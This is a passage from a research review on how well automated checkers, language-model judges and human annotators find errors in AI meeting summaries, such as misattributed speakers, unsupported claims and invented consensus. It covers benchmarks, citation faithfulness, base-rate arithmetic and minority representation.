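A tester could reduce the risk by running a second search for later turns in which the same speaker returns to the subject, and checking whether they cancel the claim. This would add 1,000 tokens per claim, bringing the total to 80,000, still a twelfth of the tokens needed to read everything. The search would have to look for more than similar wording, or it would miss Ana's retraction again.

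### How much of the conversation around a turn to include

Retrieving single turns can also make true claims fail the check. For example, "Dev, could you run it by Thursday?" supports a claim about a security test only if the checker also sees the turn where Ben says what "it" is.

Mujahid and colleagues tested six checkers on summaries of science fiction stories, court judgments and scientific papers, and measured how scores changed when the checkers also saw the sentences around the matching ones in the source. For the court judgments, the average score from one checker, AlignScore, rose from 0.36 with only the matching sentences to 0.64 with two neighbors on each side. Two entailment-based checkers barely changed. The study didn't have people assess the summaries, so a higher score doesn't prove that the checker became more accurate. It does show that a score can depend heavily on how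 many neighboring sentences are included, a setting readers rarely hear about.

The researchers also had GPT-4o reword the summaries without changing their meaning, and the scores often changed. Several checkers had trouble with logically equivalent negations, which is worrying for meetings, where "Ben objected" and "Ben did not agree" may be the same claim. Most checkers also gave lower scores to broad claims about the stories and judgments, for which the evidence was scattered through the text, as it would be for "The team agreed" in a meeting summary.

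### Do checkers get worse as the source gets longer?

Reading the whole transcript avoids the retrieval problem, provided the checker can use what it reads. *Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared two small, fast checkers, one that could read up to 8,000 tokens and one that could read up to 32,000. They were tested on 337 answers about documents averaging 17,500 tokens, with unsupported content planted in half of the answers. The 8,000-token checker had to truncate 95% of the samples. Its recall, the share of unsupported content it found, was 6%, compared with 55% for the 32,000-token checker. The 32,000-token checker did slightly worse on short documents, so its higher recall here wasn't because it was better in general.

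This checker accepted nearly everything, although it had no access to the evidence and might have been expected to reject most of it. A user would therefore have seen few warnings and assumed that the answers were sound. Even the longer checker missed almost half of the unsupported content.

The position of the evidence also affects accuracy. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026) gave five open models a claim and the evidence for or against it, surrounded by filler from the Wikipedia article on llamas. Accuracy generally fell as the total length grew from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, and was lower when the evidence was in the middle than at either end. In one of the worst cases, with the evidence a fifth of the way in, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on claims about climate fell from 73% to 54%. Qwen3-32B's accuracy was much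 steadier. Unrelated filler is easy to ignore, but a meeting transcript has many turns on the same subject, which could make the relevant one harder to pick out.

Newer and larger models are better at checking summaries against long texts. *LongNovel* (2026) asked models whether summaries of passages from novels contained errors, some natural and some planted. The table shows balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%.

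| Checker | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.5% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 78.5% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5% | 66.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.5% | 73.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| MiniCheck-7B | 50.0% | 39.2% | 42.0% | 31.0% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy did not decline with length, so a good checker no longer has to lose accuracy on longer texts. GPT-5.2-chat's drop to 74% could be chance, because the two longest settings had only 100 summaries each. But even in the best result, roughly one verdict in six was wrong. A two-hour meeting falls between the two shortest settings in length, and no model scored above 81% at either. These verdicts were on whole summaries of fiction, so accuracy on single claims about a meeting could be higher or lower.

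*LongNovel* also tried splitting the summaries and retrieving a passage for each part. At 64,000 tokens, this raised GPT-5.2-chat's score from 81% to 83% but lowered DeepSeek-V3's from 68% to 51%. A summary passed only if every part passed, so splitting gave a less accurate checker more chances to wrongly reject it. The same can happen with a meeting summary. If a checker wrongly rejects 2% of true claims and its mistakes are independent, a summary with 40 claims, all true, has a 0.98⁴⁰ = 45% chance of passing. Reporting which claims failed is therefore better than rejecting the whole summary because one did.

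### A benchmark that checks in both directions

Finding omissions requires the opposite check. Someone lists what the summary should contain, and the checker looks for each item in the summary. Zhong, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline*, do both. They work at Cisco on the Webex meeting software (and this Zhong is not the lead author of *QMSum*). Their benchmark, from April 2026, covers 34 city council meetings, 22 private company meetings and 58 White House press briefings. It works as follows:

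1. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 each draft structured notes from the transcript, listing the topics, points and decisions. The system compares the drafts, reviews items that are uncertain or appear in only one draft, and merges the results into reference notes.
2. The model being tested summarizes the same transcript, using the same prompt as every other model.
3. GPT-5 splits the summary into claims.
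4. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 separately compare the summary with the reference notes, and the researchers average their scores.

Accuracy is the share of the summary's claims that the judges consider accurate. Coverage is the share of points and decisions in the notes that appear in the summary. Completeness is the average share of detail the summary keeps for each item it covers.

| Model | Accuracy | Completeness | Coverage | Claims per summary |
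|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.3% | 81.4% | 80.4% | 28.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 57.4% | 84.3% | 87.5% | 37.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.3% | 88.6% | 94.2% | 40.5 |

The stronger models scored higher on completeness and coverage, with all differences statistically significant, but none of the differences in accuracy were significant. A later run on the council and company meetings had similar results. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, completeness rose from 78.9% to 85.2% and coverage from 79.4% to 87.5%, while accuracy rose only from 73.9% to 74.5%.

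The judges compared the claims with the reference notes and never with the transcript, so the 45% of GPT-5.1's claims they marked inaccurate were not necessarily made up. If a council member mentioned a budget figure that the notes leave out, a summary that correctly includes it gets a claim marked wrong. This is more likely to happen with more detailed summaries. Of all the inaccurate claims, the judges labeled 58% as unsupported by the notes, 33% as fabricated, and only about 1% as contradicting the notes.

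GPT-5.1's accuracy was 42.0% for press briefings, compared with 68.8% for council meetings and 70.0% for company meetings. Its briefing summaries contained about 1.4 claims for every item in the notes, while the ratio was close to one for the other meetings. In one briefing, GPT-4.1-mini's summary had about 48 claims, of which each judge marked about 31 as unsupported by the notes and none as contradicting them. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the notes were too coarse, but they haven't yet tested this with more detailed notes. They propose a separate label for claims that the transcript supports but the notes omit. When GPT-4.1-mini graded whole summaries against the same notes, GPT-5.1's briefing summaries scored 98.6%.

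The two judges also differed by 11 to 14 percentage points on the accuracy of a typical summary, far more than the three points separating the models. Human reviewers corrected the notes for the company meetings, but the study did not compare the judges' scores with human ratings of the summaries. The 28-model study by Zhou and colleagues is still the better evidence that coverage has improved faster than faithfulness, because it checked facts against the conversations themselves.

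The published error labels have no category for a wrong speaker, so the benchmark can't measure how often the models misattributed a statement. Checking against notes also takes a fair amount of compute. In the surviving logs, the three checks used about 35,000 tokens per judge, or 70,000 for both, not counting the tokens used to write the notes.

### What a citation proves

A summarizer can also cite the turns behind each sentence, as in "Ben objected to shipping until a security test passes (turn 2)," so that the checker doesn't have to search for them. This makes swapped names especially easy to catch, because a simple program can compare the name in the sentence with the speaker label on the cited turn. If the summary credits the objection to Ana and cites turn 2, the names don't match. The comparison doesn't work if the transcript has the wrong label, and it isn't enough to check a sentence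 like "Chloe agreed with Ben."

A correct citation shows that the cited turn supports the sentence, but not that the model used that turn to write it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) illustrates the difference with the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin." A model may generate this from its training data and then cite any document that agrees, so the citation is correct even though the answer didn't come from that document.

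Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a model can be made to cite a different passage. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, a question and five passages, and had it cite one passage per sentence. Then they copied four words from one of its sentences into a passage that sentence had not cited, and asked again. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still among the five passages.

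The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0% and 14.8% of sentences on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on questions about other web pages. The added words caused the change, because without them the model would have given its original answer again. Three versions of the model that other researchers had trained to search for correct answers were no better, which suggests that rewarding right answers doesn't teach a model to cite the right source.

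Anyone who opens the cartoon summary will see that it doesn't support the answer, but a citation makes people less likely to check. The experiment used a small model and written passages, so the rate for current meeting assistants may be quite different. But the kind of words planted in the experiment occur naturally in meetings. In a long argument about the release date, people who want to "ship on Friday", people who oppose it and people who are only asking what it means will all use the phrase.

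Checking a decision also takes more than one cited turn, since it needs at least a proposal and its acceptance. *Where did you get that?* found that allowing three source sentences instead of one made attributions more accurate, at the risk of adding weaker ones. Even a full set of citations can't show that nobody objected later. The faithful summary of the constructed meeting ends with "The group did not settle on a date", and there is no turn to cite for this because it reports something that didn't happen.

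## How well do language-model judges and human annotators find the errors?

Checking a claim always requires judging meaning, such as whether "I might have time" supports "Dev will run the test". The checker is either a person or a language-model judge, which is a language model prompted to grade a summary or find errors in it. Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels, so the result also depends on how reliable the labels are.

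### Ten kinds of error in short dialogues

DIAL-SUMMER, from Ramnath and colleagues, tests judges separately on each kind of error. It sorts the errors into two levels, one for speakers and whole turns and one for what is said within a turn.

| Level | Error | What the summary does |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Wrong turn sequence | Puts turns in the wrong order |
| Dialogue | Missed turn | Leaves out a whole turn, other than a greeting |
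| Dialogue | Speaker misattribution | Swaps or confuses the speakers |
| Dialogue | Speaker identity bias | Assumes a speaker's gender, race or similar trait |
| Dialogue | Viewpoint distortion | Presents what a speaker said as fact |
| Within a turn | Wrong linking | Attaches details to the wrong things, as when roasted beets and potato salad become roasted potatoes and beet salad |
| Within a turn | Changed meaning | Alters the meaning of a phrase, for example by turning a question into a statement |
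| Within a turn | Extrinsic conversation | Reports something that nobody said |
| Within a turn | Extrinsic context | Adds an outside explanation, such as a speaker's motive |
| Within a turn | Missed conversation | Leaves out any detail at all |

No category covers merged positions or invented consensus, so an annotator would probably have to label a false agreement as changed meaning or extrinsic conversation.

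The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B summarize 200 conversations between a person and an AI assistant from a widely used Anthropic collection. Two in-house annotators checked each summary for each error, marked the sentences at fault and gave their reasons. The researchers then settled disagreements themselves and removed eight poor-quality items, leaving 192 summaries with 835 sentences.

About 70% of the summaries distorted the conversation or added something to it. Ramnath and colleagues count viewpoint distortion separately and found it in 20.8%. They also found that 29.7% of the summaries missed a turn and 73.4% missed some detail, though they call the standard for missed details unrealistically harsh. No summary made assumptions about a speaker's identity, perhaps because the only names were "Human" and "Assistant".

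About 24% of the 192 summaries contained a wrong turn sequence or a speaker misattribution, so at most 46 contained a misattribution. It usually appeared in a single sentence, which means no more than about 5.5% of sentences were misattributed.

These dialogues had 4 to 20 turns, alternating between two speakers, one of whom mostly asked for help while the other gave it. In a long meeting, several people may make similar suggestions, and the turn that shows who said what may be hundreds of turns away. The error rates and the judges' scores may therefore not carry over to meetings.

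### What the judges caught

Ramnath and colleagues measured the judges by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty items flagged and the share of sound items passed. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here. If 5% of sentences are faulty, a judge that passes everything is right 95% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is only 50%.

Each judge received a definition of one error with examples, then checked every sentence of a summary for it. For missed turns, it checked every turn of the dialogue instead. The researchers ran each check five times and combined the answers. One flagged sentence was enough to flag the whole summary. The table gives balanced accuracy per summary.

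| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed turn | 82.9% | 60.3% | 64.3% | 54.8% |
| Wrong turn sequence | 78.4% | 73.4% | 72.7% | 54.4% |
| Viewpoint distortion | 78.0% | 56.8% | 52.0% | 57.4% |
| Extrinsic context | 72.9% | 73.2% | 63.6% | 63.5% |
| Speaker misattribution | 70.8% | 72.9% | 69.7% | 58.7% |
| Wrong linking | 68.8% | 54.1% | 53.0% | 57.5% |
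| Extrinsic conversation | 62.8% | 64.7% | 62.4% | 50.0% |
| Changed meaning | 55.0% | 51.6% | 51.9% | 47.8% |

The language-model judges were moderately good at detecting speaker misattribution but little better than guessing at detecting changed meaning. This is a serious weakness for meeting notes, where replacing "might" with "will" can turn a possibility into a promise. Ramnath and colleagues suspect that the models apply a looser standard to changes in wording than the study's fairly strict annotators did. If so, some of the low scores reflect different standards rather than missed errors.

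In a separate experiment, the judges flagged sentences that contradicted the dialogue or added to it, using either a basic prompt or a longer one that named and defined DIAL-SUMMER's error types. The longer prompt raised balanced accuracy on whole summaries from 65.4% to 68.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 67.2% for GPT-5, but lowered it from 64.4% to 61.0% for Llama. GPT-5 did just as well with an older list of error types that had no speaker or turn errors. The gains for single sentences were between 0.2 and 4 percentage points.

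Giving each error type its own prompt may help more. Ferracane and colleagues used ChatGPT to find unsupported passages in summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca. It reached a balanced accuracy of 64.8% with one general prompt and 70.3% with a separate prompt for each error type. Both versions included examples and a second step that checked each passage against the dialogue.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

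Suppose a meeting assistant writes 1,000 sentences and credits the wrong speaker in 5% of them, which is close to the upper limit in DIAL-SUMMER. Suppose also that a judge correctly classifies 70% of the faulty sentences and 70% of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong speaker | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Right speaker | 285 | 665 | 950 |
| Total | 320 | 680 | 1,000 |

Only 35 of the 320 flags, or about 11%, are correct. The judge makes mistakes at the same rate on both kinds of sentence, but there are 19 times as many sound sentences to make mistakes on. In general:

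share of flags that are correct = s × p / (s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of sentences that are faulty, s is the share of faulty sentences the judge flags, and c is the share of sound sentences it passes.

The example assumes that s and c are equal, but a balanced accuracy of 70% doesn't imply this. A judge that flags 50% of faulty sentences and passes 90% of sound ones also scores 70%, and about 21% of its flags would be correct. If the two rates were reversed, 9% of its flags would be correct. Studies should therefore report both rates. If the rates are equal, a judge needs to be right 95% of the time for half of its flags to be correct.

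A second judge could reduce false reports. If two such judges made their mistakes independently and the assistant reported only sentences that both flagged, 22% of the reports would be correct, but the pair would miss about half of the errors. Real judges often make the same mistakes, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

A judge can still help estimate how common an error is, even if its individual flags are unreliable. Here it flags 32% of sentences, more than six times the true error rate, but a tester who knows s and c can correct for this:

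p = (share flagged + c − 1) / (s + c − 1) = (0.32 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.70 − 1) = 5%

The correction is very sensitive to c. If the judge really passes 72% of sound sentences and the tester assumes 70%, the estimate falls to 0.25%. The tester would need to check the judge on many sound sentences to measure c precisely enough.

### A collection of faulty meeting summaries

Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp (2025), in *What's Wrong?*, tested error detection on actual meetings, which averaged about 9,000 words. They released QMSum Mistake, a set of 200 automatic summaries in which annotators marked errors of nine types: repetition, incoherence, poor language, partial omission, total omission, coreference errors, hallucination, faulty structure and irrelevance. Of the 200 summaries, 169 contained an error. The summaries came from five models that are now obsolete: LED, DialogLED, Pegasus-X, GPT-3.5 and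 Phi-3.

Kirstein and colleagues also tried to correct the summaries. Language models first identified the errors, which the system then turned into feedback for rewriting the summary. The researchers report that a language model identified the errors with high accuracy and that the rewritten summaries were more relevant, informative, concise and coherent. These four qualities don't include faithfulness, so a rewrite could improve on all of them and still credit one speaker's proposal to another. The result therefore doesn't show that the method corrects misattribution.

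The same researchers then built MESA, a system that scores meeting summaries. Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp (2024), in *Is my Meeting Summary Good?*, tested it on 170 summaries from QMSum Mistake, with GPT-4o as the judge and the two kinds of omission combined. For each error type, MESA works in three steps:

1. GPT-4o lists passages that might contain the error.
2. It decides whether each one really does and how serious it is.
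3. It rates the harm to the summary from 0 (none) to 5 (very high).

Using the three steps instead of asking for a rating directly raised balanced accuracy from 85.3% to 89.0% for coreference errors, from 71.0% to 77.6% for hallucination and from 93.0% to 95.3% for omission. The coreference category includes unclear references and missing names as well as misattributed statements, so the 89.0% doesn't measure speaker misattribution alone.

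These scores are much higher than those in DIAL-SUMMER, even though the meetings are far longer. One likely reason is that older models' mistakes were easier to detect. When Ferracane and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether whole summaries were consistent with a dialogue, its balanced accuracy was 73.0% on summaries by older models but 60.3% on those by GPT-4 and Alpaca. A judge that works well on QMSum Mistake therefore needs to be tested on current summaries before anyone relies on it for them.

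### What a panel of judges adds

MESA can also use a panel at each step. One copy of GPT-4o drafts an answer, three others challenge it, and a moderator combines their responses. The panel made the ratings more consistent. Over three runs, the standard deviation of the average coreference rating fell from 0.26 to 0.11. A panel that also included Phi-3, Llama 3.2 and Gemini 1.5 Flash gave broadly similar results.

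The panel's ratings were also too severe. On the scale from 0 to 5, its average rating for coreference errors was 3.2 points away from the human average. Kirstein and colleagues then compared MESA's ratings and reasoning with the human annotations and added the resulting advice to its prompts. This reduced the gap from 3.2 to 2.5 points for coreference and from 0.9 to 0.2 points for omission.

To get an overall quality score from 1 to 10, MESA combines the ratings:

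impact = Σ (sₙ × cₙ × iₙ) / Σ (cₙ × iₙ)

quality = 1 + 9 × (5 − impact) / 5

For each error type n, sₙ is the rating, cₙ is the judge's stated confidence and iₙ is a weight. The weight is 1.1 for omission, hallucination and irrelevance; 0.9 for repetition, incoherence and language; and 1.0 for coreference and structure.

Suppose a summary credits every decision to the wrong person and gets the worst possible coreference rating, 5, but 0 for every other error type. If the judge is equally confident in all its ratings, the impact is 5/8 = 0.625 and the quality score is 8.9 out of 10. If the judge also counts the errors as hallucination and gives that type a 5, the quality score is still 7.6. The coreference rating is therefore a better guide than the quality score to whether the names are right.

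MESA's scores tended to be modestly lower when human annotators found errors. The best version had a correlation of −0.35 with the presence of coreference errors, compared with −0.21 for G-Eval, the prompt-based grader from the CHiME experiment, which the researchers had adapted to the same error types.

### How far people agree

QMSum Mistake's annotators agreed well with one another. Kirstein and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha:

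α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The annotators' alpha was 0.79 for coreference, 0.82 for hallucination and 0.83 for omission, but lower for structure (0.75) and language (0.73), which are more a matter of taste. Agreement was high even for omission, which might seem the most subjective category, after a week of training in which the researchers revised the guidelines, mainly to clarify what counted as an omission. High agreement can therefore mean that annotators learned the same rule, which another team might not share.

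People agree less when they have to mark the exact words at fault. In the study by Ferracane and colleagues, the two fact-checkers' markings matched at an F1 of 67%, even though the conversations were short.

Sood, Gardiner and Condell (2026), in *Token Distribution versus Data Volume*, compared human and model judgments of single facts. Qwen2.5-72B had judged facts from summaries of 30 meetings, written by a version of Mistral-7B that the researchers had trained for the task. Two annotators independently relabeled 741 of its decisions. The study used Cohen's kappa, which adjusts the agreement between two raters for chance:

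κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If two people each accept 90% of facts at random, they will agree 82% of the time. An observed agreement of 90% would then give a kappa of only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

The human annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.79 to 0.84. The language-model judge agreed with them at 0.71 to 0.76 on completeness, but only at 0.57 to 0.63 on faithfulness and conciseness. In 87% to 94% of the cases where both annotators disagreed with the judge, it had accepted a fact that they rejected, so Sood and colleagues treat its scores as upper limits.

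The 28-model comparison by Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to check individual facts. If that judge was similarly lenient, even GPT-5's score of 98.2% on meetings is too high. MESA was too strict, so researchers can't assume that judges err in a particular direction.

### Errors that annotators miss

The annotators of QMSum Mistake spent an average of 37 minutes on each summary and completed about seven a day. At that rate, having three people annotate each of 170 summaries would take about 315 hours in total.

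Even 37 minutes is only enough to read 9,000 words at about 245 words per minute, roughly a normal pace, with no time left to check the summary. Annotators may have worked faster on meetings they already knew from another model's summary, but they probably couldn't search the whole transcript for every claim. Agreement between annotators doesn't reveal errors that all of them missed.

By the usual definition, a single unsupported claim makes a text unfaithful. If supported claims count as 1 and unsupported claims as 0, the text's label should be the lowest of its claims' scores. A sentence with two supported claims and one unsupported claim should therefore get 0, but its average is 0.67, and an annotator who goes by overall impression might pass it. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) looked for such errors.

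One study used 4,903 human-labeled sentences from TofuEval, which covers broadcast interviews and council meetings, and 5,367 from a similar dataset, MSumBench. A language model split each sentence into about five claims, and five small or mid-sized open models checked the claims. For every judge on both datasets, the human labels correlated more closely with the average of a sentence's claim scores than with the lowest score. For Qwen3-32B on TofuEval, the correlation was 0.47 with the average and 0.34 with the lowest score.

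Mistakes by the judges could produce the same pattern, because one false alarm changes the minimum much more than the average. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked at sentences that people had labeled faithful but that contained a claim all five judges had rejected. These made up 13.9% of the faithful sentences in TofuEval and 9.8% in MSumBench. The researchers read ten from each dataset and confirmed four errors in TofuEval and five in MSumBench.

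Annotators had accepted summaries containing the kinds of error that matter most in meeting notes. In one confirmed case, the summary said a resolution had passed with unanimous support, when the source reported only that "the ayes have it". In another, the summary said a city would provide 10.4 acres for housing, when the source contained only a recommendation to approve the terms.

Ten sentences per dataset are too few for a reliable rate, but if the pattern holds, about 5% of the sentences that people labeled faithful contain an error. In the other reviewed sentences, five judges had agreed on an error that the researchers could not confirm.

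Errors that annotators miss can make a good judge look bad. Suppose annotators label 50 sentences faulty and 950 sound, but 5% of the "sound" ones contain errors. A perfect judge would flag all 50, plus the 47 or 48 faulty ones the annotators missed. Its balanced accuracy would still be 97.5%, but nearly half of its flags would count as false alarms. Researchers should recheck a sample of the apparent false alarms against the transcript before blaming the judge.

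### Why planted errors are easier to find

Testers can avoid some of these problems by planting errors in summaries, since they then know what is wrong. *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge* (2025), the report on a competition to write meeting minutes, describes an extreme version of this. Testers took GPT-4's minutes of 91 European Parliament meetings and replaced 45 sets with minutes of a different meeting. A GPT judge rated the mismatched minutes 1.2 for relevance on average, and the others 4.7. Its ratings for grammar barely differed, at 4.8 and 5.0.

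The judge could clearly distinguish good writing from relevance. But minutes of the wrong meeting conflict with the transcript almost everywhere, so this test is weak evidence that the judge would notice one wrong name.

Swapped speakers are a harder test, and MARC, the evaluator behind MeetingProbe, caught 93 of 95 (98%). This figure isn't directly comparable with GPT-5's 70.8% balanced accuracy on natural misattributions in DIAL-SUMMER, because it counts only the errors caught, while balanced accuracy also counts false alarms. If GPT-5 had also caught 98% of the natural errors, it could have passed only 44% of the summaries without misattributions. It more likely missed a fair number of errors.

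Natural errors are probably harder to find than planted ones. A planted error usually contradicts a clear statement in the transcript. If a tester changes "Ana proposed shipping on Friday" to "Ben proposed shipping on Friday", the judge only has to find the turn where Ana proposed it. A summarizer is more likely to go wrong where the transcript is unclear, and the judge then has to resolve the same ambiguity. For example, when Chloe says "I agree with him", she could mean either Ben or Dev.

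A planted error may also contradict the rest of the summary. If the next sentence still describes Ben's objection to Friday, a reader could suspect a mistake without seeing the transcript. However, a model that has misunderstood the meeting may write several consistent sentences that are all wrong.

Tests with planted errors often contain far more errors than real summaries do. If half of the sentences in the base-rate example were faulty, 70% of the judge's flags would be correct, instead of 11%.

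Tests with planted errors are useful for ruling out weak judges, because a judge that misses obvious swaps is unlikely to catch subtle ones. Testers can make the tests more realistic by planting errors at ambiguous points and rewriting the surrounding sentences to match. They would still need a sample of natural errors to find out how much harder those are to detect.

### When a judge grades its own family

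Language-model judges may also favor summaries written by the same model or a related one. The AutoMin organizers report that GPT-based evaluation favored GPT's minutes. According to Sood and colleagues, a GPT-4 baseline ranked first in the competition when GPT was the judge, but not on metrics that compared the minutes with human-written references.

This evidence is weaker than it seems, because reference-based metrics can be biased against GPT models. When Sood and colleagues compared six models, GPT-4o had the lowest average BERTScore. Between 15% and 26% of the lines in its minutes were formatting that the reference minutes lacked. On council meetings, it had the highest recall of the six but the lowest precision. A GPT judge may therefore have given higher scores for a familiar style that lowered scores on the other metrics, and neither effect has much to do with whether the minutes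 name the right speakers.

When a judge model is related to the model that wrote the summary, their shared mistakes may be a bigger problem for detecting misattribution than their shared style. If the summarizer wrongly takes "him" to mean Dev, the judge may read the transcript the same way and accept the sentence.

Researchers often try to avoid bias toward a judge's own model family by choosing a judge from another family, as Sood and colleagues did. Ramnath and colleagues excluded the summarizer, Llama 3.3 70B, from their judges but included its relative Llama 3.1 70B, and they warn that this judge's results could be biased. Its score on speaker misattribution was close to GPT-5's, which shows no obvious sign of bias. But because the summaries all came from one model, the study can't separate a judge's preference for that model from its general ability.

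A better test would have models from two families, such as GPT and Claude, summarize the same meetings. People would mark the misattributions, and a judge from each family would check all the summaries. If the GPT judge caught 60% of the errors in Claude's summaries but only 45% of those in GPT's, while the Claude judge did better on GPT's, that would be good evidence that judges overlook their own family's errors. If both judges caught fewer of GPT's errors, those errors would simply be harder to find.

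## How can merged positions and invented agreement be measured?

A summary can misreport who agrees with whom even when a checker can trace every sentence to a turn, as the summary that leaves out Ben's objection does. To find such errors, a tester has to compare the positions people took across the whole meeting with those in the whole summary. Researchers have asked people whether a summary represents them, compared the arguments for and against each proposal, and recorded each person's position in a table.

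### Four ways to misreport agreement

A summary may drop a minority view. If nine people support a plan and one opposes it, a summary that gives only the supporters' reasons suggests that nobody opposed the plan. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) warns that language models often smooth over disagreement, so that summaries "project a consensus that does not exist".

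A summary may also merge two speakers' positions. For example, "Ana and Ben want to ship on Friday once a security test passes" combines Ana's date with Ben's condition.

A summary can report a tentative proposal as a decision, an error that Khairy and colleagues call overstated finality. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) lists opinions, proposals and decisions as separate kinds of meeting content, but instructions to a summarizer can blur the distinction. One prompt in *You need to MIMIC to get FAME* (2025) tells the model to frame points "as decisions or facts" and suggests the wording "It was agreed". That prompt generates summaries of imaginary meetings from Wikipedia articles, so it did not misreport any real speakers, but the same instruction in a meeting assistant would make this error more likely.

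Finally, a summary may count silence as assent. *Inferring Acceptance and Rejection in Dialogue by Default Rules of Inference* points out that most ways of accepting a proposal leave the listener to infer the acceptance. Even a spoken reply can be weak evidence of agreement. In *Common Ground Tracking in Multimodal Dialogue* (2024), a study of three people solving a task together, "yeah, I suppose" is enough for a statement to count as accepted by the group. A summary that reported this as "everyone agreed" would leave out the speaker's reluctance.

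A real decision can also hide disagreement. *Op-Fed* (Kanganis and Keith, 2025), a study of transcripts from the committee that sets US interest rates, cites earlier research that found the committee's formal votes were almost always consensual, although members disagreed notably in the discussion. "The committee agreed" would be accurate about such a vote but misleading about the members' views, so a tester needs to record votes and views separately.

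### Asking people whether a summary represents them

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested summaries of public consultations, in which people answer a question separately instead of talking to each other. The study had three stages:

1. For each of ten questions, 300 people in the United States wrote an opinion, giving 3,000 opinions in all. Five questions had two sides, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone. The other five were open-ended, such as how to improve tipping.
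2. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, summarized sets of these opinions and produced 750 summaries.
3. Another 4,500 people, six for each summary, wrote their own opinion on the question. They then rated the summary from 1 to 5 and compared it with a second summary.

The raters judged whether the summary reflected their own perspective (representativeness), how much useful information it gave (informativeness), whether it was balanced (neutrality), and whether they would approve of policymakers using it to make decisions (policy approval).

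The researchers gave the same task to general-purpose language models, whose scores never correlated with the human ratings above 0.4. They therefore trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, on 3,600 of the human responses. On the remaining 900, its rank correlation with the raters was 0.47 for representativeness and between 0.38 and 0.49 for the other three criteria. On two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible working, the correlation fell to 0.20 for representativeness and 0.05 for informativeness. The judge is therefore moderately useful on the ten questions it was trained on and unreliable on others. Only one person rated each item from a given point of view, so the study can't show how well two people with the same opinion would agree, which would indicate how good a judge could be.

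DeliberationJudge scored summaries by 18 models on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages ranged from 0.55 for the smallest model to 0.62 for GPT-5-mini. Scores improved as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then leveled off.

### How minority opinions fared

The researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on whether US tariff policy would do good or harm, and another 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. They asked participants whether their view differed from most Americans' views, and treated those who answered yes as the minority. Minority opinions scored lower on representativeness for every model. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.

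The researchers also defined minorities without asking anyone, using software to turn each opinion into a vector and find opinions unlike others on the same side or topic. By this definition, the average gap was 0.03 on tariffs, 0.04 on AI and 0.036 across all ten original questions. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed from everyone else by 0.001.

These gaps are consistent but fairly small. The 1-to-5 ratings span only half of the judge's scale, so 0.036 corresponds to about 0.3 of a rating point. The two definitions also identified mostly different people, with an overlap of less than 10%. One person who felt in the minority had written that they were unsure about tariffs and wanted more data, as many others had. Another person made a rare argument, linking tariffs to conversations about race, but did not feel that their view was unusual.

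All of these minority scores came from DeliberationJudge. The random groups rule out group size as an explanation, but they don't rule out that the judge has trouble recognizing unusual opinions in a summary, which would produce the same gap even if the summaries were fair. Researchers could settle this by asking people with unusual opinions to rate summaries of sets that included what they wrote.

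When the researchers tested GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B, they found no consistent effect of an opinion's place in the list. However, the study's introduction mentions order bias, and Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, cite the study as evidence that the order of the opinions affects the summary.

### Feeling represented and being reported accurately

A summary can be rated highly for representativeness and still be inaccurate. Suppose the participants in the constructed meeting read "The group agreed to ship on Friday after a security test." Ana sees her date and Ben sees his test, so both might give the summary a 5, even though the group never agreed to this. People may be especially willing to accept an error that makes their own view look more popular.

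An accurate summary can also get a low rating. In the deliberation study, the 4,500 raters were not the people whose opinions the models had summarized. If a rater's view appeared nowhere in the source, a faithful summary had to leave it out, and the rater could fairly say it did not represent them. The raters were also not asked to check the summary against the source opinions, so their neutrality ratings measure whether the text seemed balanced. The later DeliberationJudge scores avoid the first problem because the model compared each summary with the opinions that went into it. But the model was trained to predict ratings from people whose opinions had not been summarized.

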